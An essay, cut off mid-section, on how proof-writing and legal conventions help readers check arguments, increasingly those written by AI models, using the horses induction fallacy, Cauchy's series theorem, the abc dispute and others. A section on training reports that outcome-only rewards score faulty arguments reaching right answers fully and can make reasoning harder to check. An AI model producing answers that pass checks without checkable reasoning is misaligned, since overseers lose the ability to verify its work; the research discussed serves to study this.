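# Writing conventions in mathematics, law and science as a means of checking machine reasoning

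## What a writing convention does for the person checking an argument

Mathematicians, lawyers and scientists follow writing conventions, which are shared rules about how to set out an argument. A mathematician states a theorem before proving it and names the earlier results the proof relies on. A judge writes out the reasons for a ruling, and a scientist describes an experiment's method separately from its results. These conventions differ a good deal between fields, but in each they help a colleague who had no part in the work find its steps and test them.

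AI language models now write arguments in these fields too, and in mathematics many of those arguments are correct. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) describes the First Proof trial, in which experts refereed four AI systems' solutions to ten research problems whose answers had never appeared online. On seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed minor revisions at most. But the style is often unfamiliar. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), AI proofs tend to work from foundations where a mathematician would cite an established shortcut.

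The way a model writes an argument matters even if the argument is correct, because a reader usually doesn't know that yet. Much of the reason for reading a proof is to find out whether it is correct, and bad writing can make that harder, though it doesn't make a theorem less true. This may be a reason for developers to train models to keep human conventions even where another style would be just as correct. Tao adds that the writing still matters after a computer has confirmed a proof if nobody understands it, including the people who prompted the AI. Sites such as the public database of Erdős problems (open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős) already hold dozens of AI-generated submissions, and for a substantial number of them no expert has yet volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it.

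### One false proof, written twice

Mathematics teachers have long used a false proof that all horses are the same colour. It relies on induction, a method for proving that a statement holds for every whole number. The writer shows that the statement holds for the first number, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. MIT's *Induction and the Well Ordering Principle*, a textbook chapter, compares this to students queuing for sweets. If the first student gets a sweet, and whenever one student gets a sweet the next one does too, then every student in the queue gets one.

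Harvey Mudd College's *All Horses are the Same Color* and a class worksheet from Dartmouth both give the horses proof in a few sentences of prose. Without even the few labels they keep, it goes roughly like this:

> One horse is the same colour as itself. In a bigger group, if we leave out the last horse, the rest share a colour, by what we already know about smaller groups. If we leave out the first horse instead, the rest also share a colour. These two groups overlap, so their colours must be the same. We can keep adding horses like this for ever, so all horses are the same colour.

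The conclusion is absurd, so there must be a mistake somewhere, but a reader checking each sentence finds little specific to object to. "A bigger group" could mean three horses or three hundred. Someone who pictures a dozen will accept the sentence about overlap, which is true for a dozen horses.

Here is the same argument in the form that the MIT chapter teaches:

> *Claim.* For every whole number $n \ge 1$, the following statement $P(n)$ is true: in any set of $n$ horses, all the horses have the same colour. *Base case.* $P(1)$ is true, because one horse has the same colour as itself. *Inductive step.* Let $n$ be any whole number with $n \ge 1$, and assume $P(n)$. Take any $n+1$ horses and number them $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_{n+1}$. By $P(n)$, the first $n$ horses share a colour. By $P(n)$ again, the last $n$ horses share a colour. The horses $h_2, \dots, h_n$ are in both groups, so $h_1$ and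 $h_{n+1}$ each match them. Therefore $P(n+1)$ is true. *Conclusion.* By induction, $P(n)$ is true for every $n \ge 1$.

This version is exactly as false as the other, but the inductive step now has a stated range. It has to work for any $n$ from 1 upwards, so a checker can try it at 1, then at 2, and write down which horses fall in which group:

| $n$ | First $n$ horses | Last $n$ horses | Horses in both groups |
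|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | none |
| 2 | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_2, h_3$ | $h_2$ |
| 3 | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $h_2, h_3$ |

At $n=1$ the two groups have no horse in common, so the argument doesn't show that $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same colour, and the step from one horse to two fails. Every later step is valid. If any two horses did match, for example, any three would too. But the proof can reach $P(2)$ only from $P(1)$, and every later case depends on $P(2)$, so one failed step is enough to defeat the proof.

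The reader still has to check an argument written in the conventional form, and one convention, the three dots, makes that harder. The MIT chapter attributes the error to them, because "$h_2, \dots, h_n$" gives the impression that there are some horses in the middle, when at $n=1$ there are none. Meyer (2012), in the lecture slides *Bogus Induction*, gives the same diagnosis, "mislead by ellipsis". The second version gives the reader a precise instruction about which cases to try, but a reader who doesn't try them can be misled by either version.

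Students who know that something is wrong often misidentify the error. According to the MIT chapter, some object that the proof assumes $P(n)$, which is false for two or more horses, but this answer would earn no marks. The inductive step only has to show that *if* $P(n)$ is true then $P(n+1)$ is, and it does so from $n=2$ onwards, although both statements are false.

### The jobs that conventions do

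The loose version is about "all horses", a phrase with no number for an induction to work on. The conventional version must first restate the claim for every $n$, so the reader knows from the start what the proof must show. Stanford's *Proofwriting Checklist* requires students to state their assumptions and goal at the outset, to make them less likely to hand in "a completely correct proof of the completely wrong theorem".

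Conventions also separate what the writer assumes from what the writer has derived. In the loose version, the phrase "by what we already know about smaller groups" presents an assumption as knowledge. The conventional version replaces it with "assume $P(n)$", so a reader can check that the writer assumes nothing more.

A checker can also look at the support for each step. Two sentences of the inductive step begin with "By $P(n)$", which is their justification. The next sentence, about the horses in both groups, has no justification, and it is the one that fails. A checker who only looked for a reason beside each statement would stop there. A Stanford rule with a similar effect is that each sentence of a proof should set up a goal, introduce a variable, or combine earlier results into something new.

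Finally, a convention can show the reader where to look for a fault, as the stated range and the word "any" did for the horses. Stanford suggests thinking of a proof as a dialogue in which the writer chooses some variables and the reader chooses the arbitrary ones. The $n$ in the inductive step is arbitrary, so the reader can pick 1. Less formal signals also help. Tao describes the "natural friction" in human proofs, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result used in the proof), which shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. In Tao's view, AI writing often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the novel part, and a very polished proof can make hard and routine steps look equally easy.

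A reader who doubts a step may have found something milder than an error. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 and distinguish four kinds of finding. A confirmed error requires evidence such as a false statement or a counterexample. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can restore without changing the claim. One of the ten proofs has a likely example, an optimisation that the text calls "direct" without showing the steps. The fourth category covers checking that did not go deep enough to support a verdict either way. Readers can sort a doubt into one of these categories much more easily when the text shows what is meant to justify each step.

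Some conventions don't help a reader check an argument in these ways. Stanford describes its rule about complete sentences and paragraphs as purely stylistic, and defends its rule about introducing variables on the grounds that breaking it tends to go together with errors of logic. That pattern comes from grading beginners and may not hold for AI models. An argument for keeping some conventions may therefore not apply to the rest.

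### Legibility and checkability

Legibility is how easily and reliably a reader can tell whether a written argument is right. AI researchers have not settled on a single meaning, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists several. Some studies measure how well a weak checker can catch bad answers, while others ask an AI judge whether a person could follow the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measure whether a weaker model can take over a partial piece of reasoning and get to the right answer. The definition above is closest to the one in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where an output is legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors.

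Kirchner and colleagues also give a technical version, checkability, which involves two parties. The prover is the model that writes a solution. The verifier, usually a weaker model or a person, judges it. Checkability then has two parts:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a model of the same kind writes on purpose to fool it.

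Meeting only one of the two requirements is easy, since a verifier can avoid rejecting correct proofs by accepting everything, or avoid accepting false ones by rejecting everything. Somebody who accepts the loose version of the horses proof has failed on soundness. The student who objects to assuming $P(n)$ is right to reject the proof as a whole, but would also reject the valid step from two horses to three on the same grounds, which is a failure of completeness. Professional checkers make that mistake too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit whose claim of an error in one of the OpenAI proofs was later withdrawn. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

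Outside formal logic, neither people nor models are perfectly complete or sound, so Kirchner and colleagues ask only that the verifier accept most correct solutions and rarely accept wrong ones that a prover has produced with limited effort. Both properties depend on the reader as well as the text, so a specialist may be able to check a proof that a student can't follow. An argument can be easy to check even if it has little to do with how the model found its answer.

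### Three texts a model can produce

The reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its answer. It is roughly like a mathematician's scratch paper, false starts included, and no discipline expects scratch paper to follow its conventions. MIT's *Writing Proofs*, a set of tips for students, warns against handing in a "stream of consciousness" and observes that the best order for presenting ideas is usually not the order in which they occurred to the writer. Often, readers never see the trace. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave the proprietary models out of their comparison because the companies released only summaries of the traces.

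The written argument is the text a model produces for a reader, such as a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a legal memorandum or the discussion of an experiment.

*Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) gives the standard definition of a formal proof as a finite list of statements written in a formal language. Every statement must be an axiom or an assumption, or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. A computer can check every application of the rules, and programming languages such as Lean exist for writing proofs in this form. Such proofs tend to be extremely long and may give a mathematician little insight.

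All of these can exist for one result, and a check on one doesn't carry over to the others. Sienicki and Sienicki report that, for the ten OpenAI results, an internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote formal versions in Lean. The computer verifies the statement in the Lean file, but somebody still has to confirm that it means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. *Danus* (2026) documents a related difficulty in a system of AI agents that builds up a record of separately verified facts. The record runs to hundreds of facts for a single theorem, so it would be correct but unreadable if printed in full. When the system rewrites the record as a paper, it introduces new errors, typically where it compresses several facts into one, so it has to check the finished manuscript again.

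The question of whether models should keep human conventions mainly concerns the written argument, which is the text people read when they decide whether to believe a result. Mathematicians, lawyers and scientists developed their conventions for that text.

### Why a reward for correct answers is indifferent to style

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. A program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program can extract the model's final answer and compare it with the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the simplest form of this reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning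 that led to it.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times, earning a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets it right twice. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the four attempts' average reward (0.5) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.5), so each right attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1. A clean derivation with every step labelled and a tangle of half-sentences both score +1 if they reach the right answer. So does a faulty argument that happens to reach it, while a clear argument with a slip in its last line scores −1.

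A reward for correct final answers neither favours nor penalises conventional writing, so a model's style can drift as training changes its habits. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the correctness of its final answers and required only that it put its reasoning before its answer. They left the reasoning otherwise unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of thought might limit what the model could discover. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response.

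That was a reasoning trace, where untidiness matters less. But Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correct answers also made written solutions to grade-school problems harder for people to check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, saw a less uniform effect when they trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. For 17 of the 40 kinds, the reasoning was less sufficient for this after training, even though accuracy improved overall.

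Developers can score more than the answer. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that a second model could use, the reasoning improved and accuracy held up. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems by scoring the proof separately from the final answer, and also scoring whether the reasoning, proof and answer agree.

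## How mathematicians' standards of proof formed

Mathematicians developed their rules for writing proofs over more than two thousand years. They adopted some after an argument had gone badly wrong. Others came from the needs of teaching, from taste, or from the authority of whoever set the fashion at the time. The rules adopted because of errors are obvious candidates for helping a checker, and rules of taste might help too, but their origin gives no reason to expect it.

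### Euclid and the traceable step

Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, opens with definitions, five postulates and a few general principles, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Numbered propositions follow, and each proof should use only these assumptions and earlier propositions. Modern editions print the number of the earlier result beside the step that uses it, but editors added most of these references. Euclid more often repeats the earlier result in nearly the same words, so that a reader who knows the book can recognize it.

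A sceptic can check a theorem in Euclid's *Elements* by tracing its proof back through the earlier propositions it relies on. According to the biographer John Aubrey, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes came across Proposition 47 of Book I (Pythagoras's theorem) in a library, swore that it was impossible, and followed the proof back from one proposition to another until he believed it. Gamburd (2026) argues in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Enlightenment thinkers prized Euclid because anyone with enough patience could verify a theorem instead of accepting it on his authority.

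The proof of the first proposition in Euclid's *Elements* has a gap. To build an equilateral triangle on a segment $AB$, Euclid draws one circle centred on $A$ through $B$ and another centred on $B$ through $A$. He takes a point where they cross as the third corner. He has a postulate for drawing the circles and a definition that makes the sides equal, but none of his assumptions guarantees that the circles share a point. If $A$ is $(0,0)$ and $B$ is $(1,0)$, the circles cross at $(\tfrac12, \pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. In a plane containing only points with rational coordinates, both of those points would be missing and the circles would never meet. The crossing looks too obvious in the diagram to need proof, and geometers did not supply a full set of the missing axioms until around 1900.

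Euclid left no explanation of his format, so nobody knows whether he wanted it to catch errors or to organise a course of teaching.

### Right answers from bad arguments

Seventeenth-century calculus did not meet Euclid's standard. To find how fast $x^2$ grows, a follower of Newton would let $x$ increase by a tiny amount $o$, so that $x^2$ increases by $2xo + o^2$. Dividing by $o$ gives $2x + o$, and dropping the leftover $o$ gives the correct answer, $2x$. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley mocked such vanishing increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities" and pointed out that the division requires $o$ to be nonzero, while the last step treats it as zero.

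Berkeley accepted the answers but thought the method made two mistakes that cancelled out. His purpose was religious. He addressed the book to "an infidel mathematician" and argued that people who reasoned like this were in no position to sneer at the mysteries of faith. Colin Maclaurin replied in 1742 with a treatise that derived the results in the Greek manner, but most mathematicians on the Continent carried on as before. Their answers kept agreeing with astronomy and with each other, so the faulty reasoning caused them little trouble.

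Teaching changed how mathematicians wrote more than Berkeley did. Gamburd describes rigour as "tact made teachable" and dates the modern standard to the École Polytechnique, a Paris engineering school that admitted students by examination. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, lecturing there in the 1790s, tried to found calculus on power series, which are infinite sums of powers of $x$. Augustin-Louis Cauchy replaced these with limits in his *Cours d'analyse* (1821), a textbook for the school. Cauchy could soon also point to an error in Lagrange's method. The function $e^{-1/x^2}$, with the value 0 at $x=0$, has every derivative equal to zero there, so the method could not distinguish it from the constant function 0, which has the same power series.

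### Cauchy's theorem and the missing condition

The *Cours* contained an error of its own, at least as modern readers understand it. Cauchy stated that if every term of a series is a continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) and the series converges, then its sum is continuous too. A simple series shows what can go wrong. For $x$ between 0 and 1, take

$$x + (x^2 - x) + (x^3 - x^2) + (x^4 - x^3) + \cdots$$

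Nearly everything cancels, so the first $n$ terms add up to $x^n$. If $x$ is less than 1, $x^n$ shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, so the sum of the series is 0. If $x$ is 1, $x^n$ is always 1, and so is the sum. Every term is continuous, but the sum jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 1$.

Cauchy's proof splits the sum $s(x)$ into the first $n$ terms, $s_n(x)$, and a remainder, $r_n(x)$. A small change in $x$ changes $s_n(x)$ only slightly, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remainder is negligible when $n$ is large. So a small change in $x$ should change $s(x)$ only slightly. The trouble lies in the word "large", because how large $n$ has to be depends on $x$:

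| $x$ | Terms needed to bring the remainder below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |
| 1 | 1 |

No number of terms is enough for every $x$ at once, because however large $n$ is, the remainder at $x = 1 - 1/n$ is still roughly 0.37. As in the horses proof, the writer never stated the range of the faulty step.

The repair was a stronger condition called uniform convergence. A series converges at each point if, for every $x$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $N$ such that $|r_n(x)| < \varepsilon$ whenever $n \ge N$. It converges uniformly if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a single $N$ that works for all $x$ in the interval. The proof then goes through. Choose one $n$ that keeps the remainder below $\varepsilon/3$ everywhere, then a change $h$ small enough that $s_n$ moves by less than $\varepsilon/3$:

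$$|s(x+h) - s(x)| \le |s_n(x+h) - s_n(x)| + |r_n(x+h)| + |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

Cauchy's version breaks down at $r_n(x+h)$, because an $n$ that suits $x$ may not suit $x+h$.

Mathematicians took decades to work this out. In 1826, Niels Henrik Abel reported that a series of sines was an exception. According to *Where did the examples of Abel's continuity theorem go?* (2020), his paper set out to fill a gap in an existing proof. Abel did not name the missing condition. Philipp Seidel and George Stokes published further exceptions in the 1840s. *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) describes Cauchy as "curiously silent" until 1853, when he restated the theorem and explained why an example like Abel's did not contradict the new version. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) recounts that Cauchy tested the remainder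 at $x = 1/n$, which is similar to the test at $1 - 1/n$ in the calculation above.

Historians still disagree about what Cauchy meant. In 1853 he required the series to converge "always". Ivor Grattan-Guinness thought that uniform convergence was "tucked away" in that word, as quoted in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017). *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) objects that the modern condition involves two variables, $x$ and $n$, while Cauchy expressed his with one by letting $x$ take infinitely small values. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), Abraham Robinson, who made infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s, took the 1821 theorem to require convergence only at ordinary points and the 1853 theorem to require it at infinitesimal ones too. On that reading,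 only the 1853 theorem is true. The modern definition prevents this kind of dispute because it specifies which quantity may depend on which.

### From Weierstrass to Hilbert

Karl Weierstrass, who taught in Berlin from 1856, made this style of definition routine. His students learned to state limits and continuity as inequalities, without using motion or infinitely small quantities. He also gave them a reason to distrust pictures. In 1872 he presented the function $\sum a^n \cos(b^n \pi x)$, which for suitable $a$ and $b$ is continuous everywhere but has no tangent at any point. Many mathematicians had assumed that a continuous curve must have a tangent at nearly every point, and André-Marie Ampère had tried to prove something like it in 1806.

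Errors drove this reform, although teaching again played a part. Richard Dedekind recalled that he felt the lack of a proper foundation for the real numbers when he had to lecture on calculus in Zurich in 1858, and he worked one out that autumn.

In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), David Hilbert did much the same for Euclid. He stated as axioms facts that readers used to take from the diagram, such as which of three points lies between the others. Hilbert reportedly remarked that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer mugs. A proof that still holds after that substitution can't depend on a picture. Reviewing Hilbert's work in 1902, Henri Poincaré imagined giving the axioms to a reasoning machine. Gamburd recounts that Poincaré thought this would be deadly for teaching and desiccating for research. He valued it only as a test of whether an unstated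 axiom had slipped in, since a machine has no intuition to fill the gap.

After Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in naive set theory in 1901, Hilbert and others extended the programme to logic itself, and their work produced the modern definition of a formal proof. But mathematicians did not start writing formal proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly followed Hilbert's system. In practice, a proof needs only enough detail to convince an expert that somebody could expand it into a formal one.

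### The Italian geometers and Bourbaki

How much detail a proof needs depends on the experts who read it. Between about 1885 and 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues classified algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. They relied heavily on geometric intuition. They typically considered a curve "in general position" and trusted their experience to tell them which special cases could make the argument fail. Enriques gave a proof of a central theorem about families of curves in 1904. Severi found a gap in it in 1921, and Enriques was still trying to close it when he died in 1946.

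That theorem was true, and Poincaré had already proved it by other methods. Some of Severi's later claims were false, and David Mumford refuted one of them in 1968. Mathematicians outside the school found it very hard to tell the true results from the false ones. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, set out to write a survey of the subject and had lost confidence in many of the proofs by the time it appeared in 1935. He, Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil then rebuilt the field on abstract algebra. Of all the reforms described here, this one has perhaps the clearest link to checking, because the Italians' conventions had worked tolerably well only among readers who shared their intuitions.

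Weil also helped found Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under that invented name. They began meeting in the winter of 1934–35 because they wanted a better analysis textbook for French universities. The project grew into a treatise of many volumes, in which the general theory comes before the examples and a proof should cite only what precedes it. A margin mark, modelled on the road sign for a dangerous bend, warns readers where they are likely to go wrong. The terse, highly general style that spread from Bourbaki to the journals after the war is harder to trace to any error, and taste and the members' standing explain it better.

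Even Bourbaki did not write formal proofs. Their volume on set theory defines a formal language, but they gave up on using it because they estimated that the number 1 alone would take tens of thousands of symbols. Adrian Mathias later calculated that it takes about 4.5 trillion when written out in full.

### What referees caught and missed

Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was conventional in form, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any map, with no two neighbouring countries the same colour. Kempe argued in 1879 that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He left that country out, coloured the rest, then put it back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries, so that red countries became green and green ones red. In the hardest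 case, with five neighbours, he made two such swaps.

Each swap is valid on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which making both leaves two neighbouring countries with the same colour. Kempe had set out his argument clearly enough for Heawood to find the exact case where it failed, and to rescue a proof that five colours are enough. Nobody had tried that case sooner, even though the argument was clear.

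Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. Gamburd reports that Haken said the computer could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

Refereeing caught an error in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993. Wiles repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor before publishing about 129 pages in 1995 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). Nick Katz, one of the referees, went through his part of the manuscript line by line and sent Wiles a question whenever he got stuck. Wiles could answer nearly all of them quickly, but he couldn't answer the one that exposed the error.

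The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, with some 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years, the exhausted referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which finished in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the other theorems that now have formal proofs. Better prose would not have enabled the referees to certify Hales's proof, because writing conventions make each step easier to check but do not reduce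 the number of steps.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The referees of the Kepler proof knew what they had to check, but many readers of Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture have never worked out what to check. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with $a + b = c$ and no common factor. Let $d$ be the product of the distinct primes that divide $abc$. Usually $d$ is larger than $c$, but not always. For $1 + 8 = 9$, the primes are 2 and 3, so $d = 6$. The conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are only finitely many cases with $c > d^{\,1+\varepsilon}$.

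In August 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four long papers on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he said proved the abc conjecture. The papers introduced their own vocabulary, including "Hodge theaters", "prime-strips" and a "log-theta-lattice". Within months, O'Neil's *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) argued that something counts as a proof only if it can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. Five years later, other mathematicians were still not convinced. Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes Brian Conrad as saying that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would express confidence in the proof even off the record, and Frank Calegari as saying that mathematicians were reluctant to call it wrong because they could not point to a definite error.

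Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) that "there is no proof" and that small modifications would not rescue the strategy. Their objection concerns Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. They simplified the theory by treating several copies of the same object as one, and found that the argument then gives nothing useful. Mochizuki maintains that the copies must stay distinct. *easy as abc* (2022) quotes his reply that it is "completely false" to call the omitted details inessential.

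Each side accuses the other of failing to prove its case. Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, complains of vague doubts without rigorous proofs. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) repeats the point and notes that no journal has published the Scholze–Stix manuscript, while his own papers have passed peer review. The journal that published the four original papers belongs to his institute, and he was its chief editor when it accepted them in 2020. *Latest on abc*, a post on the physicist Peter Woit's blog, calls this unhelpful. Scholze said at the time that his judgment had not changed. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, rejects the Scholze–Stix argument, holds that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, and offers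 a theory that includes IUT as a special case.

Peer review has not settled the matter, and neither has formalisation so far. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, considers the logic of the theory "rather simple" and wants a Lean version mainly as a record that nobody can misread. His group's code is still a skeleton that covers only the end of the disputed step. A separate team in Japan, Project LANA, is also trying to prepare the theory for Lean. The team was still suspending judgment in July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. A computer can't check the step until someone can state it precisely, and the team reported that the papers do not clearly explain why two of the calculations are "tautologically equivalent".

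In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that they initially released only the Lean statements, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. A complete proof would settle the conjecture but would not by itself show whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

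### What proof is for

O'Neil holds that a proof has to persuade, while Hilbert's definition doesn't mention readers. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for decades over whether a proof must persuade its readers, and their answers lead to different views of what a written proof should do.

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, published as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue about Euler's formula for solids, $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula: $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. A cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside does not: $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$. One pupil wants to declare that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. Lakatos prefers to search the proof for the hidden assumption that the hollow cube violates, then add it to the theorem. He tells the history of Cauchy's theorem in the same way: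 Abel restricted himself to a safe class of series, while Seidel found the missing condition by examining the proof.

In Lakatos's view, a proof is valuable partly because the point where it fails is informative, which is a reason to state its assumptions explicitly. But he also criticised the Euclidean style, arguing that a textbook that opens with the definition of uniform convergence hides the failed proof that explains why the definition is needed, so students have to accept it on authority.

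Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a written proof does not make a theorem trustworthy by itself. Confidence grows as colleagues read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and errors tend to surface along the way. The error in Kempe's proof fits this account, though it took eleven years to surface. They concluded that formal proofs about computer programs would never earn such trust, since nobody would want to read them. Flyspeck counts against that conclusion, because its formal proof removed a doubt that twelve expert readers could not, even though hardly anyone will read it.

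Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried more about results that never receive a full proof. In a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, they proposed that mathematicians label speculative work as conjecture, and that whoever later proves it get a good share of the credit. Otherwise, they argued, a famous mathematician can announce a theorem, take the credit, and leave a field where nobody knows what has been proved or gains by finding out. They cited as warnings the Italian school and William Thurston, whose sweeping results on three-dimensional spaces had circulated for years with incomplete written proofs.

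Thurston's reply, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), argues that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to produce theorems, and that proof is one means of doing so. He lists several ways of thinking about a derivative, including as a slope, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. These are logically equivalent, but a person who knows only one understands less than a person who knows them all, and a formal definition conveys only one. He also doubts that formal checking is what makes mathematics reliable. He argues that mathematicians mostly catch errors by thinking critically about ideas, and that a flawed proof of a well-understood idea is usually easy to fix.

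His evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems in quick succession about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in what he called a conventional, formidable style. Within a few years people were leaving the subject. Outsiders found the papers hard to get into and thought he would soon prove everything worth proving. For three-dimensional spaces, he instead spent years on lectures, notes and conversations, and a thriving field grew up around him.

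This approach is weak because it depends on access to Thurston. Other mathematicians took until the late 1990s or later to publish complete proofs of some of the results, and a reader who had never met him or his students had good reason to side with Jaffe and Quinn. Such a reader needs a text that can be checked without help, though colleagues may learn more from half an hour at a blackboard. The foliations papers also show that readers can learn little from a text that satisfies the conventions, which is a separate failing from being wrong. Tao applies Thurston's measure of success, "whether what we do enables people to understand", to proofs written by AI.

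### What the history can show about machines

The errors in this history are faults in the arguments, whoever wrote them. A model can also let $n$ depend on $x$ without saying so, or make two changes at once that are valid only separately. Rules that make such steps explicit, like stating what a quantity depends on, should therefore also help someone checking a model's proof. The history gives much less support to the rules that come from Bourbaki's taste.

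We can't tell from this history how much any of the rules helps. Nobody compared mathematicians who followed a convention with mathematicians who didn't, and historians know only about the errors that somebody eventually found. Mathematicians changed their methods, teaching and notation at the same time as their writing, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

People also developed these conventions for human authors. Gamburd claims that for three centuries, apart from a few contested cases, mathematicians accepted only results that at least one of them understood. During that time, readers could take a well-organised proof as some evidence that its author had thought it through, although Kempe's case shows that this evidence was never very strong. A model trained on millions of well-organised proofs may produce more of them whether or not its reasoning is sound. Katz found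 the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by questioning Wiles, who eventually had to admit that he had no answer. A referee can question a model too, but only experiments can show whether its answers would expose a gap or hide it.

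## How legal writing lets others check a decision

In most court cases, each side pays someone to find faults in the other side's argument, whereas a referee who checks a mathematical proof usually has nothing to gain from finding a fault. The loser can often appeal to a higher court, which reviews the decision. Later courts also read the decision, because lawyers in similar cases ask them to follow it or to distinguish it, which means showing that the new case differs in a way that matters.

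Readers can seldom refute a legal argument as conclusively as Heawood's map refuted Kempe's proof, because two competent judges may read the same statute differently. Legal conventions often help readers find exactly where they disagree and see what supports each side.

### An argument about snails

Law students learn to set out an argument in four steps, called IRAC. As *L-MAD* (2026) describes them, the writer identifies the legal *issue*, finds the governing *rule*, *applies* the rule to the facts and draws a *conclusion*.

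In the Cour de cassation's *Renforcer la confiance dans le processus de décision* (2025), judges of France's highest civil and criminal court retell a story that Stephen Breyer, a former US Supreme Court justice, uses to explain his work to schoolchildren. A biology teacher boards a train to Paris with twenty live snails in a basket, and the ticket inspector tells him to buy tickets for them. Her case would look like this in IRAC form:

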